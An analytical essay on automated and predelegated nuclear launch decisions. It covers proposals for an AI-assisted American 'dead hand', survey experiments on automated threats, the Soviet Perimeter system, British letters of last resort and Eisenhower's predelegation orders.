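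Under the fourth option, the president would keep control of policy by deciding in advance which response should follow which kind of attack. The system would then judge whether an attack was under way and which of the agreed scenarios it resembled, and direct the forces to carry out the response approved for that scenario. Lowther later described this as changing the order of steps from "detect, decide, direct" to "decide, detect, direct".

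The name "dead hand" is misleading, because this system would not wait for the leadership to die. Lowther and McGiffin themselves say that it would assess the inbound threat, and so would go well beyond a dead-man switch. In *Strangelove redux*, a report for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Field (2019) points out that it would not necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion either. It is an automated form of launch on warning, so the Cold War false alarms are direct evidence against it.

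Five years later the two men described the proposal in more detail in the War on the Rocks article *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. After an election, in peacetime, the president would work through a comprehensive set of attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. These choices would go into a system with two modes.

| Step | Manual mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
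| Assessing the warning data | Algorithms, faster than today | Algorithms, faster than today |
| Choosing a response | The president, who sees the option closest to the earlier choice | The system, which picks the option closest to the earlier choice |
| Authorizing it | The president | The system |
| If the president is silent | Nothing happens | The response goes ahead |

In a crisis, the president could switch the system from manual to automatic and notify the adversary that the system would answer any strike. The system is therefore default-to-hold in manual mode and default-to-launch in automatic mode. The article describes no step at which the president approves or vetoes a particular response once automatic mode is on. Presumably the president would have to switch back to manual in time to stop one.

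Lowther and McGiffin say that their design avoids giving artificial intelligence decision-making authority. The president does choose the responses in peacetime, but the design leaves artificial intelligence to decide whether an attack is real, as Petrov had to in 1983 when his screen showed incoming missiles.

Their main safeguard is to have several algorithms of different designs perform each task, with a human stepping in unless all of them reach the same assessment. If three algorithms each raise a false alarm in 1 percent of cases and their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong together once in a million cases. But a cause that misleads all of them, such as a training tape in the wrong computer, pushes the figure back toward 1 percent. Requiring unanimity also makes the system less likely to respond to a real attack without human help. If each algorithm recognizes a real attack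 95 percent of the time and their misses are unrelated, all three will recognize it only about 86 percent of the time. In the other cases the decision goes back to a human with a few minutes left, which the system was meant to prevent.

The later article is most persuasive about the president, who at present would have to choose a response within minutes while aides tried to move him somewhere safe. According to Lowther and McGiffin, presidents don't take part in the exercises that rehearse this. A choice made calmly, after hours of discussion, may well be better than one made in a panic. But the president gets that benefit in manual mode too, so this is a good reason to make presidents prepare, not a reason to use the automatic setting.

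### The replies

Critics answered the 2019 article within weeks. In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019), an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, disputes the claim that leaders have less and less time to respond to an attack. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle follows a path that is hard for defenders to predict, but over a long distance it is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so leaders would get more warning. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, can threaten ports and coastal cities but cannot reach an air base in Nebraska. O'Brien concedes that cruise missiles fired at Washington from submarines offshore are a real danger, but they were already a danger in the Cold War, and he sees no sign that the threat has grown.

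In October 2019, Lowther replied to critics in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Lowther, 2019). He argued that glide vehicles, stealthy cruise missiles, cyberattacks and electromagnetic pulse together endanger the command network, and that new equipment alone may not save enough time. He also said critics had overlooked the original article's other three options and treated its provocative title as the whole argument. Field had read the original article as clearly favouring the AI option.

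Even if Lowther is right about the weapons, his solution does not work against all of them. Automation shortens the time between detecting an attack and ordering a launch, but a stealthy cruise missile is dangerous because sensors may miss it. If they do, the software has no data to process, and being able to choose a response in one second instead of six minutes does not help. Better software might pick out fainter signals, but that is an argument for using AI in early warning, which O'Brien would welcome as an aid to human analysts. If the first evidence of an attack is an explosion over Washington, only a system that can act after the explosion will help.

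Critics also doubted that a machine could judge an attack correctly. O'Brien argues that an adversary has every reason to feed false data to American sensors before a crisis, and will attack the sensors and communication links once fighting starts. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned the program that mastered Go, but O'Brien answers that a Go player always knows where the pieces are. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Field that engineers would have to train the warning software entirely on simulated data because there are no real attacks to learn from. This also weakens the safeguard of using several algorithms, because systems trained on the same simulations may share the same blind spots.

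Lowther has a fair answer to part of this. He says sceptics expect AI to be right every time, even though people make mistakes from stress, groupthink and bias. The world has avoided nuclear accidents through layers of protection, without needing any individual to be perfect, and an automated system would have layers too. In 1979 and 1980, however, some of the layers that worked were people who had time to doubt what they saw. Automatic mode calls on people only when the algorithms disagree, so nobody would be called if all the algorithms made the same mistake.

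The most basic disagreement is about whether the United States needs to hurry. Horowitz told Field that a secure second strike makes some loss of warning time tolerable. Lowther and McGiffin object that a second strike means a first strike has already landed, with many Americans dead and perhaps the leadership among them. That is true, but launching on warning would not save most of those people either. It would let the United States use missiles that were about to be destroyed in their silos, and it might destroy some weapons the enemy had not yet fired.

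O'Brien prefers cheaper measures. He suggests mobile command posts, backup infrastructure and a new Air Force One that can refuel in flight, which would keep the president fairly safe for more hours. He also mentions sealed orders for submarine commanders. Reiner and Wehsener (2019), in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, take a middle position. They used public sources to identify 99 of the systems that make up the American nuclear command network. After interviewing specialists, they judged about 39 percent of these plausible candidates for deep learning, mostly in areas such as signal processing and communications. They expect rivals to adopt similar technology and think Washington must respond, but they do not think this requires a dead hand. They also ask how errors would add up if many subsystems passed doubtful outputs to one another, which Lowther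 and McGiffin's safeguard does not settle.

### Testing the threat on voters and members of parliament

Schelling's argument implies that people should find an automated nuclear threat more believable than one that a leader still controls. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this in three survey experiments in Britain, published as *Delegating Destruction* in the journal *International Organization*. They preregistered their predictions, putting them on record in advance.

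In the scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still governs Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound to help defend. According to the 2025 preprint, which describes the design most fully, everyone in the first study began with a version in which Putin only warned vaguely that Russian radars and satellites could detect any NATO missile attack or use of strike aircraft. They answered a set of questions, then read a second version with an explicit threat that Russia would immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

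The participants were then randomly split into two groups. One group read that Putin would make the final decision. The other read that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if early-warning sensors detected the NATO action, with a computer rather than Putin making the final decision. Both groups read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the order, and the second group also read that the agencies had confirmed the system was on.

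Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, which measured the threat's credibility. They also said how strongly they would support or oppose British participation in the strikes, which measured whether the threat worked.

The second study dropped the sentences about who makes the final decision, because a real automated system might include an override. The third used the same wording as the second, but because so few members of parliament were available, each read both threats, in random order.

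| | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 members of parliament, October 2024 |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39 percent for both threats |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower with automation | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower with automation |
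| Perceived risk of accidental use | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20 percent of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read the other threat. Automation made the threat more effective, but support for crossing the line was still between 42 and 47 percent.

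The results only partly support the commitment argument, which holds that automation makes people think a launch is more likely, and that this belief makes them more willing to back down. Only the first study found clear evidence for both steps. In the second, the public believed the automated threat more, but the evidence that they were more willing to back down was too weak to rely on. The members of parliament were more willing to back down but did not think a launch was more likely. Nine points in a sample of 117 is also only about ten people.

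Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the politicians' answers. The politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when facing a computer, which nobody can bargain with, and chosen to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought they could explain a retreat to voters more easily by pointing to something as unprecedented as an automated launch system. Both are plausible, and the first is close to Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. The second has little to do with commitment, because a politician could use the excuse without believing the threat.

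The preprint also suggests that politicians responded more to how explicit a threat was than to whether it was automated. Replacing a vague warning with an explicit threat raised their estimate of the chance of nuclear use by about 3.6 points. Handing the decision to a computer added roughly another half point, too little to distinguish from zero.

Some expected drawbacks of automated threats did not appear in the first study. An automated threat did not make people see Russia as significantly more threatening than an ordinary nuclear threat did, nor did it increase their support for military spending or their opposition to nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz suspect that any nuclear threat had already pushed these attitudes close to their limits. These results weaken the hope that political costs would deter governments from making automated threats.

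### An invasion is not a decapitation

Schwartz and Horowitz tested a threat to start a nuclear war, while the usual case for default-to-launch concerns retaliation. In their scenario, Russia is the invader, its leader is alive and in contact with his forces, and a conventional NATO operation would trigger the launch. The computer would carry out a threat that a sane leader would have strong reasons to abandon. A commitment device ought to help most with this kind of threat, because without one people have good reason to doubt the threat.

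An enemy might readily believe that a president who survived a nuclear attack would retaliate. After a decapitation strike, though, the doubt is whether anyone would be alive and in contact with the forces to give the order. A survey about Estonia cannot show whether an automated system would make an enemy less tempted to try a surprise attack on the leadership. The effect could be larger than in the survey, because the machine could retaliate when nobody is left to order it, or smaller, because the enemy may already expect submarines to retaliate. Schwartz and Horowitz leave this to future research, noting that leaders without a secure second strike might see a use for such a system. Like any survey about a hypothetical crisis, theirs records how people in no real danger expect to feel about a threat.

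In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) recommend against building automated launch systems and see their results as a warning. They contrast the Soviet Perimeter system and Lowther and McGiffin's idea, both meant to guarantee retaliation, with a country that uses automation as cover for a war of conquest. Supporters of default-to-launch have to accept both uses, because if a threat is more believable when no one can withdraw it, an invader can use it as well as a defender.

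### Secrets, bluffs and off switches

In the experiments, the participants knew that the machine existed and was on. A real government would have to convince its adversary of both, and the commitment argument fails if it doesn't.

An automated launch system can deter an attacker only if the attacker knows about it, although a secret one might still reassure the leaders who own it. Stanley Kubrick built the plot of *Dr. Strangelove* on this problem. According to Ellsberg, a former colleague of Kahn's at RAND, Kubrick took the film's doomsday machine from Kahn, with whom he had discussed it. In the film, the Soviet leader installs the machine before telling the world about it, and Dr. Strangelove complains to the Soviet ambassador that its whole point is lost "if you keep it a secret". Lowther and McGiffin's proposal avoids this mistake because the president would announce the switch to automatic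 mode.

An announcement, however, may be a bluff. Satellites can photograph missile silos but can't show whether the software controlling them needs a human order to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could make its claim more believable by demonstrating the system, announcing it publicly so that its reputation is at stake, or telling the other side in private. They think it could also stay deliberately vague, since the claim may work as long as the enemy thinks it might be true.

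Suppose a country claims to have a machine that will retaliate unless a human intervenes. If its enemy puts the chance of retaliation without the machine at r, and believes with probability q that the machine is running and would certainly fire, the claim raises the expected chance of retaliation from r to r + q(1 − r). When q is 50 percent, the claim raises a 90 percent chance to 95 percent and a 20 percent chance to 60 percent. A country with submarines hidden at sea therefore gains little from the claim, while a country whose command system could collapse in the first minutes might gain a lot, provided that enough of its weapons survive to carry out the threat.

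In the formula, deterrence depends only on what the enemy believes, so a convincing bluff deters as well as a real automatic launch system and can't fire by mistake. But news of the bluff could leak, and then people might not believe the government's next warning. A real system avoids this problem but always carries some risk of accidental launch.

The off switch is the hardest problem. Leaders want one because sensors make mistakes, and in Lowther and McGiffin's proposal the president could always return to manual mode. But an off switch can weaken the threat, because an enemy may expect to frighten or persuade the leader into using it. A living president who would have refused to order retaliation can usually stop the machine from carrying it out. With such a president, the default adds deterrence only if stopping a launch is harder than declining to order one, perhaps because there is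 too little time or because people tend to leave a machine alone.

The British experiments are slightly relevant here. In the first study, participants who read that the computer would have the final say believed the threat more and were more willing to back down. When Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence to allow for an override, the effect on belief remained, but the effect on backing down was no longer significant. The comparison is weak evidence because they also removed the matching sentence about Putin and questioned different people five months later.

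Removing the switch would make the commitment complete, but it would also bring back Kahn's objection, and nobody could stop a launch set off by another false alarm like the training tape. Keeping the switch gives up most of the commitment while the president is alive and able to use it. The system then adds deterrence mainly when the leaders are dead or out of contact, which is the situation the Soviet Union built Perimeter for.

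## How the Soviet Perimeter system treated silence

Perimeter was a Soviet backup system for ordering nuclear retaliation after an attack had killed the country's leaders or cut them off from their missiles. Some Russians called it Mertvaya Ruka, or Dead Hand. Colonel Valery Yarynich took over the project when it was in trouble and made it work. West Hawaii Today (2012) describes the system as "partially automatic" and says it went on combat duty in 1985.

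In most accounts, Perimeter passed the launch decision to a few officers in a bunker only if the Kremlin was silent and other conditions had already been met. Its default was therefore conditional, although writers usually call it a dead-man design, which suggests that the Kremlin's silence alone would launch the missiles.

### Why Moscow wanted it

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, traces Soviet nuclear procedure to a choice made in the second half of the 1960s. A high-level commission settled a dispute over strategy between rival missile design bureaus, known as the "small civil war", by recommending that the country ride out an attack and then retaliate. Launch on warning looked unattractive, partly because the Soviet Union had no radars abroad, and those on its own soil would have detected incoming missiles too late for leaders to decide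 anything before the first warheads landed.

The designers added backup command posts and extra communication channels, including Perimeter, so that someone could still give the launch order after an attack. They also worried about unauthorized launches, and set a target of making them about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

Soviet leaders found the decision difficult even in rehearsal. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009), a general recalled that Leonid Brezhnev trembled when asked to push a button during a 1972 exercise. Brezhnev asked his defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise.

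### From the Kremlin to the missiles

Put together, the published accounts give five steps:

1. Leaders switch the system on. In peacetime, Soviet forces physically could not carry out a launch order. After an alarm, the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff would confer by secure line. If they agreed, they sent a "preliminary command". This opened the channels for a launch order and authorized a reserve command post to issue one under set conditions, but did not itself order a launch.
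2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. They measure light, radioactivity, shocks in the ground and air pressure.
3. The system tests its links to the General Staff. If anyone answers, authority stays where it was.
4. If the links are dead and the sensors have registered explosions, authority passes to the duty officers in the reserve post.
5. If a launch order goes out, command rockets take off and broadcast it to the missiles from the air, in case the ground links no longer work. The United States had a rocket relay of its own.

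The fifth step has the firmest evidence, because American intelligence watched a test of it. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) reports that on November 13, 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. A simulated war room in Leningrad had sent an activating message to a radio station near Moscow, and the station sent a launch order to an SS-20 missile at the Kapustin Yar test site. The SS-20 flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to a much larger SS-18, which launched from its silo toward a target area in Kamchatka. Tracking could show only the two launches, so for the link between them Blair relied on Russians who had designed and operated the system, and on US officials who confirmed key details.

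Several authors agree on the explosion sensors and the check on the links, but their accounts are not all independent. Blair described both in 1993. Nicholas Thompson, who had just written about Perimeter for *Wired*, gave the same sequence in a radio interview carried by KPBS (2009). Podvig also gives it, but he takes the conditions from a 2003 book by Yarynich. Barrett cites Yarynich, Blair, Thompson and earlier work by Podvig.

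Accounts differ on who switches the system on. Blair says the General Staff does, by transmitting part of the unlock codes. Thompson says only that somebody in the defence ministry has to act. Podvig insists that the preliminary command requires the national leadership's involvement, and thinks it almost certain that the general secretary could not order a launch alone. If Blair is right, the military could have activated Perimeter without a politician's consent.

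Accounts differ most on the fourth step. Hoffman, in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, describes three surviving duty officers in a globe-shaped concrete bunker deep underground. Thompson refers to "some junior official", while Barrett suggests the person might be a defence official who moved into the bunker when the crisis began. The accounts also disagree about the location. Blair places the radio bunker 40 miles south of Moscow, and Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, puts the 1985 system beneath the Ural Mountains.

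### Two silences

In a simple default, only one operator can fall silent. Perimeter had the leaders first and the duty officers after them.

| Situation | What happens |
|---|---|
| The leaders never switch Perimeter on | Holds, even if an attack then kills them |
| Perimeter is on, and the leaders order a launch | Fires |
| Perimeter is on, and the General Staff is in contact, but the leaders refuse or say nothing | Holds |
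| Perimeter is on, and the links are dead, but the sensors register no explosion | Holds |
| Perimeter is on, the links are dead, and the sensors register explosions | The decision passes to the duty officers |
| The duty officers then order a launch | Fires |
| The duty officers then refuse | Holds, if the decision is theirs |
| The duty officers then do nothing | Disputed |

A surprise attack in calm times, before anyone had sent the preliminary command, would have defeated the system. Perimeter also would not have forced a reluctant leader to carry out his threat. If Brezhnev had been alive and in contact but unable to bring himself to retaliate, he would have kept the authority to launch and not used it. Perimeter dealt only with leaders who were dead or cut off, so it was a much weaker commitment device than the machine Schelling's argument would favour.

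The table's last row depends on whether the officers worked under default-to-hold or default-to-launch. Barrett writes that a human operator would make the final decision on whether to launch, but his diagram of the same process has the operator "letting Perimeter launch proceed", which sounds more like a veto. He may not have intended the difference. Podvig writes that nobody outside knows how much freedom the officers had.

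### How automatic was it?

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "automatic", which can mean that missiles take off without any help from their own crews or that nobody decides whether to retaliate. The 1984 test is good evidence that the system was automatic in the first sense. Command rockets could send launch orders to the silos and, in Blair's account, to mobile launchers, bypassing the local commanders. This would have worked even if a person decided whether to launch the command rockets.

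Blair's 1993 article does not separate automatic launch from launch by a human team. He wrote that thousands of warheads could launch automatically once the top commanders were dead. A small team would carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and the rest of the apparatus was "totally automated". He did not say whether the team was free to refuse.

Blair's later descriptions varied. Barrett cites a 1995 book by Blair for the view that the Soviets had developed the procedures but only partly deployed them. A subsequent article still described radio posts near Moscow launching virtually the whole missile force "without human intervention". By 2007 Blair was calling the retaliation "semi-automatic". When a reader quoted the article in the comments on *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Podvig, 2006), Podvig replied that Blair had mixed up different aspects of the problem. Launching missiles without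 their regimental crews, he said, had little or nothing to do with an automatic response.

Podvig's best evidence is a Central Committee document from 1985, the year Perimeter went on duty. Its author, Oleg Belyakov, headed the committee's department for military industry. He complained that officials had paid too little attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliation system, which the top command would activate in a crisis "with a notification to the adversary". Belyakov would have had little reason to ask for such a system if Perimeter had already been one. Podvig concludes from the documents that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the command system never operated in this mode.

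Hoffman writes that the Soviets drew up a fully automatic design, had second thoughts, and built a semi-automatic system instead. The Independent's *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman* quotes his description of the abandoned version, in which computers would store the attack data and "order the retaliation without human control". According to Kirkus Reviews, Hoffman reports that some Soviet commanders wanted a computer-run design because they feared that human operators might have pangs of conscience. Whoever kept the officers in the final design may have valued them mainly for that possibility.

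Former Soviet officials contradicted one another when American interviewers asked them about it in the early 1990s:

- Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said that the country had a system that would launch everything automatically once sensors registered an attack, though it would be active only in a crisis.
- Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee adviser on arms, agreed that it was operational but said that it was not completely automatic.
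- Andrian Danilevich of the General Staff said the military had considered an automatic trigger and judged it too dangerous.
- Viktor Surikov, who worked at a missile research institute, said engineers had designed one, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

One witness said the automatic system existed, but another said that same man had talked the leadership out of it. They may have been describing different designs, or the same design at different dates. The 1985 document is stronger evidence than any of these recollections because its author wrote it at the time, for colleagues who knew the facts, though it does not rule out a later change.

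### An argument for waiting

The people who worked on Perimeter said it made nuclear war less likely. Yarynich argued that it protected against hasty decisions based on unverified warnings. Alexander Zheleznyakov, another Russian source on the system, said its purpose was to cool down hotheads, who would know that revenge was coming whatever happened. Thompson makes the same case in the KPBS interview, saying the system was "built to deter the Soviet Union" from launching on a false warning. Soviet leaders might have had ten minutes to decide whether a radar signal was an American attack or a flock of geese. If they were confident someone could retaliate after their deaths, they could wait and find out.

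Suppose leaders think a warning is true with probability p. If it is true and they wait, they will still be able to retaliate with probability s. Let V be the value they place on being able to retaliate, and C the harm of launching on a false alarm. Launching at once looks better to them only if p × (1 − s) × V is greater than (1 − p) × C. If V and C are equal, leaders who give themselves a 20 percent chance of retaliating later would launch once they were about 56 percent sure of the warning. If Perimeter raised that chance to 90 percent, they would have to be about 91 percent sure. These figures are invented, and someone who thought revenge worthless would never launch. But for leaders who do value retaliation, a better chance of retaliating later means they need to be surer before launching at once, whether or not the enemy knows about the system.

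The argument is a good one, but Perimeter was only part of the reason for waiting. Soviet procedure already required the General Staff to wait for confirmation after the preliminary command, normally a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. Even if Petrov's superiors had believed the satellite warning in 1983 and sent the preliminary command, the usual procedure would have been to wait for an explosion. That makes the incident less dangerous than the popular account suggests, although Podvig acknowledges that the system technically allowed leaders to launch on warning alone.

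The leaders also kept looking for ways to respond faster. From the early 1980s, the Soviet Union spent heavily on the ability to launch while an attack was still under way, and hardened its missiles so that they could leave their silos even after warheads had hit neighbouring ones. Those launches would still have waited for the first explosions, but leaders wholly reassured by Perimeter would have had less reason to pay for this ability. How much Perimeter reassured them depended on their trust in a few officers and a chain of untried equipment, and there is no public record of a crisis in which that reassurance changed a decision.

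### What secrecy cost

The Soviets did not tell the United States about Perimeter. George Shultz, the US secretary of state when it went into service, did not know about it, and according to Thompson the Soviets did not tell even their own arms negotiators. Perimeter therefore could not have deterred an American planner considering a decapitation strike.

Thompson attributes Soviet silence about the system to habitual secrecy and to fear that the Americans, if they knew about it, might disable or trick it. He adds that the system's main audience was domestic. Barrett likewise suggests that the people who most needed to believe in it were Soviet generals, who might otherwise have pressed for a pre-emptive attack. Belyakov evidently wanted to deter the Americans as well, since he proposed notifying the adversary. Podvig doubts that telling the Americans would have worked, because they were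 already sceptical of the 1982 Soviet pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

Because the system was secret, the United States also did not know that broken Soviet communications were one of the conditions for retaliation, so it could not take care to leave them intact during a crisis.

Another objection is that leaders would switch Perimeter on during a crisis, when communication networks are overloaded, forces are on alert and everyone expects an attack. Blair thought that nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch, but that a nuclear crisis clearly increased it. In Hoffman's description, the officers left to decide would have no communication with the outside world and no chance to negotiate. Nobody could tell them if the explosion was an accident or the attack had already stopped.

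### RAND's fault tree

Barrett's study for RAND breaks this danger into parts with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a disaster and works down to the events that would have to combine to cause it. The disaster here is a Russian launch after Perimeter has wrongly registered an American attack. For that to happen, all of the following must be true:

- an operational Perimeter system exists;
- Russian leaders perceive a crisis or are fighting a conventional war, and have activated the system;
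- Perimeter registers an apparent nuclear explosion near Moscow;
- nuclear command links fail at about the same time, through a cyberattack, a crime or a technical accident;
- the operator lets the launch proceed.

In the diagram, a meteoroid or a terrorist's nuclear bomb can cause the apparent explosion if the sensors cannot tell it from an American strike. Barrett puts no probabilities on these branches, but he reports that about eight asteroids a year explode in Earth's atmosphere with the energy of at least a kiloton of TNT. In October 1990, US satellites registered one such explosion over the Pacific as a possible nuclear event, and the Defense Department took several months to identify it.

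If such explosions are spread evenly over the Earth, one should occur within 100 kilometres of Moscow about every 2,000 years. If Perimeter is active for one week a year, an explosion that close would happen while the system is active about once every 100,000 years, and the links would still have to fail at the same moment. Meteoroids are therefore a very small part of the risk.

A bomb is more worrying because it could satisfy two conditions at once. In the tree, the explosion and the loss of communications are separate events that happen to coincide, but in Barrett's accompanying scenario, a terrorist bomb in Moscow both triggers the sensors and cuts the bunker's links to headquarters. Multiplying the two probabilities as if they were independent would badly underestimate the danger. In the scenario, another bomb went off near Washington two minutes before the one in Moscow, but the official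 in the bunker does not know this. His console shows that every condition is met, and he has an hour in which he can launch.

Barrett raises the same concern about a nuclear attack by a third country such as China, which would probably strike communications and other targets at nearly the same time. The sensors would detect the same signs as in an American attack. Only the operator could suspect a different attacker, and he would have almost no evidence for it.

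These risks of war have to be weighed against the wars Perimeter might prevent. Barrett reports that some people consider it less dangerous than launch on warning. He accepts that this may be true if the sensors can tell an American attack from the alternatives and nobody can tamper with the system. He advises the United States to avoid anything that looks like preparation for a disarming first strike, because this could lead Russia to switch Perimeter on.

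### What is left of it

Russian officers have said in public that Perimeter still exists. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) notes that General Sergei Karakayev, commander of the missile forces, confirmed in 2011 that it was on combat duty. The paper also cites the defence ministry's website, which says the system was introduced in 1986, a year later than most accounts. According to Warrior Maven's *This might be Russia's scariest doomsday weapon*, Viktor Yesin, a former senior officer in the same forces, told the newspaper *Zvezda* in 2018 that the system was functioning and had even been improved.

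Perimeter can be "on combat duty" without being switched on. Thompson understood in 2009 that it was in place but not active, and that it mattered less to Russian strategy than it had to Soviet strategy. Barrett also describes a system that normally stays off until a crisis.

Perimeter's current design is much less certain. Ryabikhin calls its characteristics and capabilities unknown, and repeats an unconfirmed claim that artificial intelligence software runs the central component. Nobody has published evidence that would settle this or show whether the duty officers still make the launch decision, which any pledge of human control would depend on.

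Russian policy has also moved closer to launch on warning, the option that Perimeter supposedly made unnecessary. In its 2020 doctrine, Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it received reliable data that ballistic missiles were on their way to its territory or its allies'. In 2024 it added mass launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks these statements may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain about Russia's response. The geography that made launch on warning a poor option for the Soviet Union has not changed, and he expects the basic procedure is much the same too.

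Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, is no longer secret. In the summer of 2025, former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev invoked it in an online exchange with Donald Trump, who announced on August 1 that he was repositioning two nuclear submarines in response.

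## Orders given in advance: last-resort letters, delegated authority and delayed retaliation

Perimeter passed the launch decision to a few officers once Moscow fell silent. British and American leaders faced the same problem and dealt with it mainly through orders written or given in advance. In these conditional defaults, a leader decides what should happen if the forces lose contact with the government.

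The strongest case for giving orders in advance is that it avoids the worst failures of both default-to-hold and default-to-launch. Once a leader has left instructions for the worst case, killing the leader no longer prevents a response, and a false alarm does not put those instructions into effect while the forces can still reach the leader. A person makes the decision, perhaps with more time to think than a president has during an attack.

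Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, points out that every nuclear state gives up sole physical control of its weapons at some point, because someone other than the leader has to fire them. A government can choose only when that happens.

### Britain's letters of last resort

Every new British prime minister handwrites four identical letters on what to do in case of a nuclear attack, one for the commander of each of the country's four Vanguard-class missile submarines. At least one British nuclear-armed submarine has been on patrol at all times since 1969. Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026), an Italian news report, describes the procedure, which Andy Burnham faced when he became prime minister in July 2026. The Chief of the Defence Staff and other senior officers bring several draft letters to the prime minister's office,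 which the prime minister can use or ignore. They also have a shredder put in the room, because nobody may keep the unused drafts and notes.

Each letter goes into a safe inside another safe on board. The commander may open it only if a nuclear attack on Britain has killed both the prime minister and the person chosen to take nuclear decisions in the prime minister's place. When a new prime minister takes over, officials destroy the old letters unopened.

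The prime minister reportedly has four options:

- order the submarine to retaliate;
- order it not to retaliate;
- put it under the command of an ally, such as the United States;
- leave the decision to the submarine's commander.

UK Defence Journal attributes the list of options to a 2008 BBC radio documentary, *The Human Button*. The list has not been officially confirmed. *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* (Pashby, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Defence told the journalist it had no documents on the options and suggested asking the Cabinet Office, which administers the letters. The government has confirmed that the letters exist, but both departments have said they hold no copies of old ones.

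The few politicians who have talked about the choice disagreed. According to the Prindle Institute's *The Letters of Last Resort and MAD Ethics*, James Callaghan, prime minister in the late 1970s, is the only former prime minister to have indicated which option he favoured, and he would have retaliated, very reluctantly. Forces News reports that Denis Healey, a former defence secretary, told the BBC he would have found it very difficult to agree to using a nuclear weapon because most of the dead would be innocent civilians.

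An enemy therefore can't know what is in the safe. A prime minister can threaten retaliation in public and forbid it in the letter. Supporters of automated threats worry about this kind of bluff, and this one is unusually hard to expose because only the person who wrote the letter knows. Because of this secrecy, the letters also don't commit Britain to anything. An enemy who thinks British prime ministers are likely to share Healey's doubts has less to fear from the letters than from a machine.

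### Listening for a government

A submarine on patrol avoids sending messages because a transmission could give away its position. Its commander therefore can't call London to ask whether the government has survived. The crew has to infer this from what it can and can't receive.

According to The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews*, the crew makes successive checks after an apparent attack, including listening for radio transmissions, before the captain opens the letter. One reported check is whether the crew can still pick up the national speech station BBC Radio 4. A Polish report, Portal Obronny's *Nowy premier Zjednoczonego Królestwa i listy ostateczne*, describes a lasting loss of British broadcasts as part of the test of whether the country still functions. The government has never published the full procedure.

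Radio silence from one source is weak evidence. A station can go off the air for ordinary reasons, and a fault in the submarine's own aerial would make every station seem silent. A hidden submarine has time to check several sources over a long period, and the procedure should be much safer if the crew does this and also has separate evidence of a nuclear attack.

The letter contains the commander's orders but does not physically prevent the commander from disobeying them. Britain turned down the American offer of permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, reports that Britain chose to rely on the professionalism of its forces instead. A commander might therefore refuse an order to retaliate or, with enough help from the crew, fire despite an order not to.

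### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

President Dwight Eisenhower gave subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, a practice called predelegation. He began in the mid-1950s with weapons for defending American territory against air attack, then approved a broader authorization in May 1957 and detailed instructions for commanders in late 1959. Burr (2001) published the instructions, with parts still censored, in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*.

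The commanders who received this authority included the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. The instructions covered four kinds of attack by what they called "Sino-Soviet forces":

- missiles fired at the United States from a submarine;
- a missile, bomber or other air attack on a major American force;
- a major assault on foreign territory where major American forces were stationed;
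- a nuclear attack on the United States.

Even in an attack, a commander could use nuclear weapons only if he was out of contact with higher authorities or had no time to consult them. The authority was "effective only until" somebody could reach the president or the person acting for him. Under a 1957 draft summarized in The President and the Bomb's *"Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons" (Draft)*, commanders should also use no more weapons than necessary, strike only necessary military targets, and report to the president at once.

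The instructions for Strategic Air Command set a stricter test for retaliation. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* required that a nuclear attack on the United States had "in fact occurred", that the commander had authenticated it by procedures the president had approved, and that the commander could not reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff. On that wording, the 1960 radar report of the rising moon would not have been enough, although the passage on what the commander could do once these conditions were met is still secret. A parallel order told the Atlantic commander to warn the crews of his bombers and other manned forces that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

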